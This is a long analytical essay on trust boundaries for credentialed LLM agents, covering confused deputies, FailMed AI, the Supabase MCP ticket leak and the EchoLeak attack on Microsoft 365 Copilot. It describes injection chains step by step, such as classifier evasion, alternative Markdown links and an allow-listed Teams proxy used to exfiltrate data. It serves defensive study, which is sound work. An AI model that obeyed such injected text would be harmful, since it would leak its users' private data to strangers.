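# Whether a trust boundary can be drawn around a language model that holds privileges and can be steered by untrusted input

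## Why a model with credentials is both privileged and untrusted

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as mail search, a shell, a browser or a payment service. Most useful tools need credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens), which let an agent read private files, send messages or move money for the person it works for. The same agent often reads material written by other people, some of whom may be hostile. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's wishes. Security researchers call it indirect when it arrives in content, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while doing someone else's task.

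Engineers have long handled untrusted components by drawing a boundary around them and checking whatever crosses it. This method is awkward to apply to an agent because the model that strangers can influence also decides how to use the credentials.

### A mail assistant and a message from a stranger

Suppose the owner of a mailbox has an assistant that can search and read her mail and send messages in her name. She asks it to go through the new mail and answer anything about meetings. One message, from a stranger, is mostly an ordinary question about a conference, but part of it addresses the assistant and asks for something private from the mailbox.

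The security company Quarkslab divides such a system into a user, an application that manages the conversation, a model, the tools, and a backend that the tools reach, which here is the mail server. The application first combines its standing instructions, the owner's request and a description of the two tools into one text. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the search tool and fills in its arguments. The application parses the call, runs the search with the owner's access token, and adds the results to the text. The model then receives the longer text and produces another call or a final answer. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as the common pattern of deployed agents, with the model as the central controller that turns whatever it reads into decisions about what happens next.

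The application, not the model, handles the token, but it uses the token to do whatever the model's output specifies. Anyone who can shape that output can therefore act with the owner's authority. For this reason, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) treats the application and its tools as trusted and the model as an "untrusted parser and planner".

The stranger can shape the output because his message ends up in the same text as the owner's request. Lan and colleagues call this context flattening, in which the application joins high-privilege instructions and low-privilege web or mail content into one sequence, and the model has only a limited ability to weight them differently.

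### Five ideas from operating systems

A trust boundary is a line in a system where requests or data pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, and where something must check them. The standard example is the line between an operating system's kernel and ordinary programs. A word processor cannot write into the kernel's memory and has to ask the kernel to act for it. Microsoft uses this example in the document that sets out which Windows flaws it will patch, and distinguishes boundaries from "defense-in-depth" features, which make attacks harder but may have limits by design. Microsoft originally treated User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for consent to system changes, as a boundary. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, it gave that up before the feature shipped because an internal team had shown that nobody could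 defend it. The company kept the feature, which was still useful because it moved applications away from running with administrator rights.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a system's security guarantees to hold. NIST, the US standards institute, includes hardware, firmware and software in its definition. "Trusted" means that the system depends on a part, whether or not that part deserves trust. On Windows, the base includes administrators, and Microsoft does not treat the step from administrator to kernel as a security boundary because an administrator can switch the protections off.

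A reference monitor checks every security-relevant request against a policy, and the programs it controls can neither bypass nor alter it. When a program asks to open a file, for instance, the operating system compares the file's permissions with the rights of the user running the program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, required such a mechanism to be tamper-proof, always in use, and small enough to analyze and test completely. His example of failure was a Honeywell machine whose hardware confined each program to its own memory but suspended the check whenever the operating system worked on the program's behalf. The operating system, at 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, was too large to test completely, so it could not serve as the monitor in those cases either.

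Complete mediation requires a check on every request that crosses the boundary. Unix systems compromise on this by checking permissions only when a program opens a file, so a program that already has the file open can keep reading it after the owner withdraws permission. Saltzer and Schroeder, whose 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave the principle its usual wording, infer from it that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

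Least privilege, from the same tutorial, is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. A print service needs access only to the print queue and the printer, so it should not run with an administrator's rights. Someone who takes over the service can then damage only printing.

A language model could hardly serve as its own reference monitor, because it falls further short of Anderson's requirement for complete testing than any operating system of 1972 did. The mail assistant also fails Saltzer and Schroeder's condition about sources. A call to the sending tool looks the same whether the owner's sentence or the stranger's caused it, and the application has no other way to tell which one did. Least privilege does help, since the assistant doesn't need access to the owner's bank account. But it does need to read and send mail, and those two permissions are enough for the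 stranger's attack.

### Hardy's compiler

Security engineers had encountered a similar problem before language models existed. A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

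Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory, SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Later the staff had the compiler collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used and write them to a file in SYSX. To permit this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

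Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the code was older than the directory name, and some people were entitled to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler every time a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

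He concludes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the user to write the debugging output and authority from the licence to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare first patched the system with a new operation that let a program switch between its two authorities. Soon some applications needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

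Hardy came to favour a remedy called the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. With each request, the user gives the compiler a ticket instead of a file name. The ticket both identifies the output file and authorises writing to it, while the compiler keeps a separate ticket for the statistics file. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, gives a Unix version in which the launching program opens the debug file with its own limited rights and passes the open file to the compiler. A user who cannot open the billing file therefore cannot pass it to the compiler.

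Some of this carries over to the mail assistant. If the owner asks for a reply to one message, the application could issue a ticket valid only for that conversation, and the model could not reach the rest of the mailbox even if it misbehaved. But in this case she asked it to go through all the new mail, so the ticket has to cover the stranger's message along with everything else that came in.

A deeper difference is that a model doesn't have separate pieces of code for separate tasks. Hardy's compiler had one piece for statistics and another for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right ticket to each. According to Lan and colleagues, it is unclear in the classical case which party the deputy is serving, while with a model it is unclear what the party it serves intended.

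Some writers use the term more narrowly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for cases in which the logged-in user lacks a right that the agent holds. For example, an employee might ask for everyone's salaries when the agent's account can read the personnel database but the employee's can't. Checking the user's rights would prevent that, but it would not protect the mail assistant, because the stranger acts with the rights of the owner, who is entitled to read every message and send one to anybody.

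### Why SQL injection has a fix

SQL injection, which has plagued web sites for nearly thirty years, looks like the same problem. Most applications query their databases in SQL. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a string of SQL, and if the input itself contains SQL, the database treats it as part of the command.

Parameterised queries fix this problem. The programmer writes the whole command first, with a placeholder for the customer's name, and supplies the name afterwards. The documentation of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, describes the values as separate from the command string. The structure of the command is fixed before the database handles the name. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL into the name field, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none, so nobody has to recognise the attack. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention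 Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a software security foundation, states that the database will then always distinguish code from data, whatever the input.

Placeholders in a parameterised query can stand for values but not for table or column names, which OWASP recommends that the program choose from a fixed list. Parameterised queries also do not control who may see what. A visitor who replaces his own account number with another valid one has injected no SQL, but he will see the other account unless the program checks his right to it. Database developers therefore ended up with two separate protections, one that keeps data from becoming commands and another that checks whether a well-formed command is allowed.

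Prompts lack the first protection. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, posted on the NCSC's site on 8 December 2025. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, and a parameterised query relies on that difference. A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process corresponds to the placeholder in a parameterised query.

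Developers can wrap untrusted messages in tags and train a model to prioritise real instructions over text that only looks like instructions. David C accepts that such techniques make attacks harder, but describes them all as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. In Microsoft's terms, these techniques are defence in depth.

Even if a future model had a true second channel for data, an email would usually still need to influence what a mail assistant does, whereas a customer's name never needs to influence what a database query does. If a colleague writes that Tuesday no longer suits her, the assistant's reply should change. An assistant whose behaviour was completely sealed off from the contents of the mail would be safe but could do very little.

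### The inherently confusable deputy

David C concludes that developers should regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and stop treating prompt injection as a kind of code injection that will eventually be patched. If nobody can fix the model as Tymshare could fix its compiler, the designer's task is to make attacks less likely and limit the harm they can do. Where the remaining risk is intolerable, the application may be a poor use for a language model.

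When a model's output drives tools, designers should therefore assume that, in the worst case, an attacker has direct access to those tools. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, similarly concludes that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and should treat it as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs to be validated before it is executed.

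For the mail assistant, the rule means imagining the stranger at the owner's keyboard, able to search her mail and send messages. He could find whatever he liked and send it to himself. If he couldn't send messages, he could still spoil the owner's summary of her morning, which is a nuisance and might be worse, but he couldn't send her mail to anyone. Much of the rule's appeal is that it doesn't require estimating how clever the stranger's wording is or how well the model resists it.

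The argument's author is right to say only that there is a "good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way they can SQL injection. The fact that a model predicts tokens does not prove that it cannot learn to treat marked text differently, and models plainly do learn this to some extent. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a sandbox test of 27 models, in which a model failed a trial if it even attempted an unauthorised action. Cheaper models of the kind that companies use for high volumes of traffic failed about 60 per cent of trials on average, and the leading models failed about 19 per cent. Two of the cheap models failed every trial, and one leading model failed none.

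That last score measures how one model fared against one collection of attacks, and it doesn't show that the model enforces a boundary. Reframing an attack can change such scores considerably. In the same work, the figure for GLM-4.7 went from 28 per cent to 100 per cent when the hostile request claimed to be a necessary part of the user's task. A parameterised query has no comparable failure rate. The NCSC argument therefore establishes that current models enforce no boundary inside the prompt, and that a designer who relies on one is relying only on how the model tends to behave.

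A trust boundary might still be possible elsewhere, and David C never suggests otherwise. David C calls for deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code with no language model in it, to constrain what the system can do. The post also includes a proposal from a public discussion that a model reading someone's text should drop to that person's privileges.

### A line somewhere else

Mellafe Zuvic tested such a safeguard on a small scale. The program, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools and checks each call against a policy the operator wrote beforehand, which limits the tools the agent may use, the values it may put into them and the size of payments. Mellafe Zuvic fixed the model's output in advance as a hostile call that redirected a merchant's payouts to another account. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, carried out the call under its default settings. ScopeGate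 refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list. An attacking model that could see the reasons for each refusal then had 40 rounds to find a way through, and none of its 29 unauthorised attempts succeeded. Forty rounds is a small test, but the check offers protection that no amount of training gives a model, because a stranger's text can change what the model proposes but not the operator's list.

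Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of two general toolkits, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can see, but by default none checks whether a specific action, such as a refund to a particular account, is permitted. Unless the developer adds that check, the system has the same flaw as Tymshare's compiler, which was allowed to write anywhere in the directory.

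The payout account is an easy case, though, because a merchant knows in advance which accounts are right. The owner of a mail assistant cannot list every legitimate recipient in advance. Restricting the assistant to her existing contacts would keep her private mail from going to the stranger's address, but it would also prevent the assistant from answering a new customer, or the stranger himself if his question about the conference was sincere. A call can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong, for example if it sends a confidential attachment to a colleague who should not have it.

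Running the agent in an isolated environment has the same limit. *Kairos* (2026), a proposal for a monitor at the edge of such an environment, points out that isolation restricts where an agent's effects can reach but not what it does with the access it has. An agent under a stranger's influence can serve him without exceeding its permissions. *Kairos* also excludes harm that comes from the agent's answer alone, such as a false summary, because this kind of monitor would not stop an answer to the owner.

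The original question therefore divides into three. Can the boundary run through the model, so that the model treats the stranger's text as data, never as instructions, reliably enough for engineers to include it in the trusted computing base? Can the boundary instead run around the model, in code that holds the token and decides which calls to allow on grounds the stranger cannot influence? And what does the owner give up in either case, given that she wanted an assistant that would read mail from people she has never met and act on it?

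## An assistant serving many users: checking each request against the user's own rights

A trust boundary around a model is easiest to enforce in ordinary code when the assistant serves many users from one database. The users have logged in, so the application has a reliable record of who is making each request, and the organisation that owns the data has usually decided who may see what. When such a system leaks data, the cause is often that the application didn't check the user's permissions when the model called a tool.

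To demonstrate this fault, Quarkslab built FailMed AI, a medical assistant that explains diagnoses and summarises records for patients who log in through a web page. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, though according to a comment in the code, any model would work.

### How another patient's records come out

The test user, John Doe, is patient number 1. The application confirms that he has logged in, then sends his message to the model along with a description of one tool, which takes a patient number and returns that patient's history. If the model needs a history, it produces a tool call containing a patient number. The tool passes the number to the database, which returns the matching record, and the model uses that record to write its answer.

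John Doe asked for the history of a patient with a different number, and the assistant gave it to him. The login check had established who he was, but no later step used that information. The tool could read the whole patient table because it has to serve every patient, and it fetched whichever record the model's call specified. The database query used a placeholder for the number, but this didn't help because the other patient's number was valid data.

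Quarkslab then added a sentence to the model's standing instructions limiting it to the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when the testers sent the assistant a web page containing a hidden instruction, it returned the other patient's records again. The new sentence had changed how the model tended to behave, but the tool would still return any record to any caller.

### Taking the identity from the session

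When someone logs in, a web server keeps a session, a record that ties the browser's later requests to that person's account. The model does not write to the session, so no text the model reads can change whose session it is. Quarkslab's repair makes the tool consult the session and comes in two versions. One keeps the patient number as an argument and refuses the call unless the number matches the session. The other removes the argument, so the tool can only look up the logged-in patient. Quarkslab repeated the hidden-instruction attack with the original, weaker standing instructions in place, and the repaired tool refused it.

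Removing the argument is safer where possible, because it leaves no comparison for a programmer to get wrong. For example, an early version of ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's checking program, approved payments whose amount was the special value "not a number" because the comparison with the spending limit did not reject it.

A doctor's assistant would need the argument, though, because the doctor has many patients and must be able to say which one she means. The tool would have to check the number against a list of her patients. That list must come from the clinic's own records, and the assistant must not be able to add to it. Mellafe Zuvic makes it a general rule that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, such as through a configuration file a model drafted months earlier.

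A check inside one tool also protects only that tool. If the clinic later adds a tool for searching appointments and the developer forgets the check, the new tool can return other patients' appointments. Many databases can enforce this check themselves through row-level security, which attaches a rule to a table so that each user's queries return only the rows that user may see. A query for patient 2 on John Doe's behalf then returns nothing, whichever tool sent it. For this to work, the tool has to give the database John Doe's identity from the session. If it connects with an account that can see everything, the rule won't restrict its queries.

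NCC Group, a security consultancy, presented a similar approach at the Black Hat conference in 2025. Brauchler's *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* calls it trust binding and describes two forms. In "pinning", which Quarkslab's repair uses, the backend attaches the user's authorisation to each tool call, outside the text the model reads. In "proxying", every operation goes through the user's own session, so the assistant can do only what the user could have done by hand.

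Brauchler also proposes "trust splitting" for a problem that neither form of binding addresses. In the talk's example, a shopping assistant can buy products and look up the weather. A user asks about the weather, and the weather service's reply includes an instruction to buy a large number of books. The user may buy books, so a check on the user's rights would allow the purchase.

Brauchler therefore gives the weather report to a second model that cannot buy anything, and the model that can buy never receives the text. If the user wants a raincoat, the second model reads the customer reviews and passes back only a product's identifier, which the user then confirms. Someone who plants false reviews can still influence which raincoat the model suggests, but cannot place an order.

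### A support ticket and an all-access key

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases for application developers and publishes a connector that lets coding assistants query those databases. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. In MCP, a "server" offers tools and a "client" inside the assistant's application calls them.

In 2025 the security company General Analysis described how a customer's support ticket could expose a private table through the Supabase MCP connector (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). A developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database with the service_role key, which bypasses row-level security. One ticket contains instructions addressed to the assistant. Cursor follows them, reading a table of private access tokens and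 posting the contents in the ticket's thread, where the customer can see them.

A Supabase engineer replied on Hacker News that the company was working on finer permissions for each key, clearer warnings and a model to detect injection attempts. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages. Supabase responded more fully that September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). The company accepted that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak, but said that no customer had reported a leak through the connector. It also denied that the connector bypasses row-level security, which it said "remains fully enforced".

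That denial is true only in a narrow sense. Supabase acknowledges in the next sentence that the connector may run with higher privileges, as it did here. The database applied its rules, but they did not restrict the key Cursor was using.

Supabase's connector already wrapped query results in warnings against following any commands inside them, and the company had tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk without removing it, and now advises developers never to connect agents to production data. Willison points out that the connector's read-only mode, which Supabase's documentation recommended, would have blocked this particular leak, because the agent leaked the data by writing it to the ticket.

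FailMed and the Supabase connector both used a credential far broader than the job required, but the same repair would not fix both. John Doe had no right to another patient's history, so checking his rights stops the leak. The developer in the Supabase case was presumably entitled to read the table of tokens, so tying Cursor to the developer's own account might have changed nothing. A narrower credential would have helped, since listing tickets requires little more than read access to them. But somebody has to decide how narrow the credential should be for each task, whereas a session supplies the user's identity automatically.

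### Why a server may not pass a token on

FailMed consists of one application and one database. In larger systems, a tool often calls services run by other organisations, which don't accept John Doe's session at the clinic. Those services need a delegated token, a credential that lets a program act for a user within stated limits. Most such tokens come from OAuth, the standard used, for example, when you allow an application to read your calendar. After the user agrees, an authorisation server issues a token with a scope (what the program may do), an expiry time and usually an audience (the service that should accept it).

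Suppose the clinic runs its records tool as an MCP server, and the server has to fetch blood results from an outside laboratory. The current version of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, forbids the server from forwarding the token that the assistant presented, although that would be the easiest method. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token that was not meant for it. To call the laboratory, the server needs a separate token from the laboratory's own authorisation server.

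The Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* gives the reasons. If the laboratory accepted tokens meant for the clinic, a thief who broke into one service could use its tokens at the other. A client could also send its token straight to the laboratory and bypass the limits set by the clinic's server. Requests might be logged at the laboratory under the wrong party, which would make an incident hard to investigate.

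The same guidance applies Quarkslab's lesson to identifiers that the server itself issues. An MCP server that needs to remember something between requests, such as the contents of a shopping cart, hands out an identifier and gets it back later as an ordinary tool argument. Like FailMed's patient number, that identifier can refer to somebody else's data. The server must therefore not accept it as proof of who is calling, and should store the cart under a user ID taken from the verified token.

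The ban doesn't specify how the clinic's server should obtain a second token that still represents John Doe. One method is token exchange, in which the server trades the first token for a new one meant for the laboratory. The new token can name both John Doe and the server acting for him. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, 2026), written in May, says that every company connecting MCP to its own systems was improvising at this step. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the six changes that the July revision made to authorisation. They deal with matters such as which server issued a credential and how long-running agents renew their access, but none prescribes a method for acting on a user's behalf at the next service.

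A clinic could therefore obey the ban and still call the laboratory with one master key for all its patients, which would recreate FailMed's fault at the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a related gap in the agent services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those services can restrict which tools an agent uses, but the system that the agent calls receives the agent's identity and not the limits on what a particular person delegated to it.

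Even a token that names the right person contains little information about the task. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope such as permission to read files does not specify which files the task needs, who may receive the contents or when the task is over. An agent can finish its work and still hold a valid token.

### Whose rights, and whose wish

A stranger's message can still steer the mail assistant from the previous section into searching for something private and sending it to him, even if the assistant has all of these protections. In that case, the assistant takes the owner's identity from her session and holds a token meant only for her mail server, and the server returns only her mail. When the requests to search and send arrive, the server checks that the token is valid, belongs to the owner and covers both actions. The owner has the right to do both, so the server carries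 out the requests.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this situation: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The repair to FailMed determines whose rights a request uses, but not whose wishes it carries out. The mail assistant uses its owner's rights to carry out the stranger's wishes. Repaired FailMed has the same gap, since a page written by somebody else could still make the assistant fetch John Doe's own history. That does little harm only because the assistant has no tool for sending the history anywhere.

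Browsers are a harder case. Web sites have long had to guard against forged requests, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser submit something to another site where the visitor is logged in. A common defence ties each request to the site's genuine form. An agent working in the user's browser submits that same form, so this defence cannot distinguish the agent's request from the user's, as *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) explains.

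The form may be an OAuth consent screen, where approval gives another application access to the account. Delegated tokens rest on the assumption that a person made that decision. *The Agent Clicks Approve* represents each approval as a combination of application, account and scope, and defines a task's "authority envelope" as the set of combinations that the user's task authorises. A program could check exactly whether an approval falls within the envelope, but it is harder to work out the envelope from a request in plain English.

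Surapani and colleagues distinguish two records that a full check would need: one of who passed authority to whom, and one of where the content behind an action came from. The owner's token gives the mail server a version of the first record, but the server has no record of where the content came from. They also describe a trade-off in where to put the check. A program close to the model has access to more of the task but has less power to enforce a decision. The mail server can enforce a decision strongly, but it receives only a request to send a message, with no sign of which email prompted it.

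*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* attempts to define the missing check exactly. Under its definition, an indirect prompt injection occurs when an instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. If the user asked the agent to follow a recipe, an oven temperature on the recipe page therefore does not count as an injection, even though a stranger wrote it. The definition relies on idealised functions, which real systems can only approximate, to determine which text caused an action and whether the action serves the task.

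One of the paper's examples shows how difficult the second judgement is. A user asks an agent for the ingredients for dinner, and text on the recipe page tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to use. The paper treats this as a violation because only the user should choose the card. But it also classes the purchase as serving the task, and its formal rule excuses an outside instruction whenever the action serves the task, so the rule permits the choice of card. Better drafting could remove the contradiction, but someone would still have to decide how much a request for dinner ingredients authorises.

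*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests a cruder approximation. Before work begins, whoever starts the session declares which resources and kinds of action the task needs. The operator also lists forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading confidential documents and then sending an external message. Code outside the model enforces both the declaration and the list. So that the results don't depend on how well any model resists attack, Muruaga assumes the attack has already succeeded and inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one.

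On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and similar tasks with attacks planted in them, the success rate of attempts to steal data fell from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero. Declaring the task reduced the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent, and that of manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. The agents' completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in the other.

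Muruaga warns that broad categories of action make an attack more likely to fall within the declared task, and the system does not examine the contents of each call. Both limits apply to the mail assistant. Reading private mail and then writing to an outsider is a combination an operator would want to forbid, but the owner asked for it when she told the assistant to answer anything about meetings.

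## Microsoft 365 Copilot and EchoLeak: filters before and after the model

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that a stranger could extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, with a single email. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. When she later asked Copilot a question, the data left through the answer on her screen. The attack worked despite restrictions that make Copilot look safer than the mail assistant in the earlier examples. Copilot can draft a reply, but the user has to approve and send it. It serves only an organisation's own employees, and it draws only on material that the employee could open anyway.

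*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes Aim's findings. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based on public documents, Aim reported the flaw privately in January, Microsoft deployed a server-side fix in May, and both disclosed it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711.

### How a stranger's email reaches the prompt

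Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers an employee's question, a search step looks for relevant material in her mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and the application adds the results to the prompt. If she asks about a project, the prompt may contain her question, an internal budget and an email from someone outside the company. The researchers could make one email turn up for many different questions by writing it to cover many ordinary office subjects.

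Microsoft had put three controls around the model. A trained classifier screened incoming content for injected instructions. After the model wrote its answer, a filter removed links to outside sites. The employee's browser then applied the web page's content security policy, which lists the places from which the page may load images and other content.

### What each control took for granted

The classifier checked for text that gives instructions to an AI system. The researchers wrote their email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned an assistant, and the email passed.

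The link filter was meant to stop data from leaking through web addresses. Whoever runs a site receives the full address that a browser requests, including any private text a model has added to the end. By the time of EchoLeak, Willison had seen this trick "in a dozen different products already". Copilot's filter removed links written in the most common form of Markdown, the simple formatting language Copilot uses for its answers. But Markdown has other ways to write a link, and the chat window turned those into working links too. The filter would have been sound only if it had recognised everything the chat window could display as a link.

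A user has to click a link, but a browser fetches an image as soon as it appears. The filter had the same gap for images, so the browser's policy was the only control left. At first, this policy stopped the browser from loading an image from the researchers' server.

The policy allowed more than two dozen addresses and groups of addresses, most of them Microsoft's own services. The researchers searched these for a service that would fetch content from elsewhere when asked. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal sites, but it worked only if the victim had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They found another in Teams that didn't require this. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy permitted, and Teams passed it on to the outside server with the private data still in the address.

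Ravia counts Copilot's source citations as a fourth safeguard, because they might lead a reader to wonder why an answer relied on a stranger's email. This safeguard depended entirely on the model, which followed the email's instruction to leave the citation out.

### Why a classifier cannot be the boundary

A classifier that reads only a message's text cannot distinguish a manager's routine request to gather last month's figures from an attack in which a stranger sends the same sentence, expecting an assistant to act on it. The difference lies in who wrote the message and what its reader can do. Giving the classifier the sender's address would help a little, but customers and suppliers make requests all day, and treating every outside request as hostile would block much of the mail that people want help with.

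The other difficulty is that a classifier learns from examples. Ravia argues that good collections of real injections are scarce, and that an injection can hide behind almost any topic, tone or language. Microsoft has since added to the supply by releasing over 370,000 prompts from a public contest in which more than 800 people tried to defeat prompt-injection defences. More examples should help a classifier miss fewer attacks, but an attacker can still choose new wording after training, or tune it against the classifier itself.

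Microsoft has also developed TaskTracker, which looks for injections in the model's internal activity instead of the prompt's text. This avoids part of the problem with reading text alone, but TaskTracker is still a detector, and Microsoft (2025) acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to detect indirect injection with certainty.

Ravia would rather judge an email by its origin than by its intent. The report defines an "LLM scope violation" as a case where instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. It compares the email to a Unix program with few rights that reaches protected files through a more privileged program, much as in Hardy's story of the compiler. Origin is a better test than intent because the mail system usually records whether a message came from outside. However, once the email and the budget are in the same prompt,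 no ordinary code can stop the model from combining them.

The separation therefore has to happen earlier. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and include outside mail only when the user asks. A stranger's email could then never affect an answer about an internal project unless the user had asked for outside mail. But an employee who asked how a contract was going would get an answer that left out the customer's latest message, and if she asked Copilot to include outside mail, a stranger's email could affect the answer again. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external communications out of Copilot in certain contexts. They also describe a change that strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming content.

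### Why a list of allowed destinations leaks

An allow-list is a more promising place for a boundary because it doesn't depend on judging intent. The browser sends a request only if the address is on the list. But the list restricts only which server the browser contacts, not what that server does next. In EchoLeak, the Teams service was a second confused deputy. The attacker couldn't make the browser contact an outside server directly, but could make it send Teams a request to contact one.

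Web developers call this server-side request forgery, and it is much older than language models. Because of it, an allow-list in effect covers every place that a listed service can be induced to contact. Whoever maintains the list has to know what each service will fetch, and for whom. Several entries on Copilot's list covered whole families of addresses, so a new feature at any of those addresses could open a route without anyone editing the list.

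Reddy and Gujral recommend a stricter policy that allows only addresses belonging to the application's own organisation, and only those the application needs. A shorter list would leave fewer services to check. Requiring that the organisation own the addresses would not add much protection, though, because the attack went through Teams, which Microsoft owns.

Another of their suggestions, a signed media proxy, is stronger. The browser would load every image through one relay, which would accept only addresses with a valid, short-lived signature. The signature would work like Hardy's capability, because the model could write any address but couldn't produce a valid signature for it. For this to work, the application must not sign addresses just because they appear in the model's answer.

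Reddy and Gujral predict that the signed proxy and the strict policy would stop a leak that needs no click, but that tagging outside text in the prompt would not. They ran no experiments.

### What the layers achieved

EchoLeak can also be read as a partial success for layered filters. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2025) that the team needed about three months to reverse engineer Copilot. Each control forced the researchers to find another flaw, and early versions of the attack worked only if the victim clicked a link or accepted an invitation. Many attackers would have given up or chosen an easier target. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, the company could fix it for every customer at once.

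The evidence that nobody was harmed is fairly good. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Ravia writes that Aim knew of no affected customers and that Microsoft had confirmed there were none. The lack of complaints proves little, because a victim would have noticed at most a broken image. But the leak passed through a service Microsoft operates, so the company could at least look for traces of it.

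The flaw was still severe. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 9.3 out of 10. An attacker would have had to do the three months of work only once, and each further attempt would then have taken one email. As far as Aim knew, a customer's administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. Making an attack take more work therefore protects ordinary targets much better than it protects an organisation whose files are worth three months of a specialist team's time.

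### Probabilistic and deterministic defences

In July 2025, a month after the disclosure, Microsoft described how it defends against indirect prompt injection. It divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does.

Microsoft classes the measures closest to the model as probabilistic. They include carefully written standing instructions and a technique called Spotlighting, which makes outside text look different from the user's request. The application can put random markers around that text, insert a special character between its words, or convert it to another encoding that the model can still read. Microsoft also classes Prompt Shields, a classifier it sells to other developers, as probabilistic.

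The deterministic measures limit what a successful injection can do. Administrators can label sensitive files and keep Copilot from summarising them. Microsoft also blocks known ways of extracting data, including Markdown images, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported as a way to leak data. For risks that neither kind of measure handles well enough, the company asks the user to approve the action, as with drafts in Outlook. Microsoft says it designs its systems so that some injections can succeed without harming customers.

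That is the right aim, and the NCSC shares it. But EchoLeak, which the account doesn't mention, shows that a deterministic control can still have many gaps. The link filter and the browser policy were both deterministic code. The filter removed every link it recognised but let the rest through. The controls lacked what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation.

Complete mediation is hard to achieve for an assistant's output. Microsoft's list of ways to leak data includes images, links, tools and covert channels, in which an observer learns something from whether the assistant used a tool. Asking for approval before sending an email closes only the email path.

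In its later guidance to developers on indirect injection, Microsoft builds on the same division, advising them to combine both kinds of defence and give agents only short-lived privileges. Its researchers are also working on labels that track where data came from. In a separate post, Microsoft says that it keeps adding protections to Copilot and that several previously reported behaviours can no longer be reproduced. But Aim's researchers had told Fortune that EchoLeak came from a fundamental design flaw in agents. If they were right, other attack chains would turn up even after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

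### SearchLeak and ReLeak

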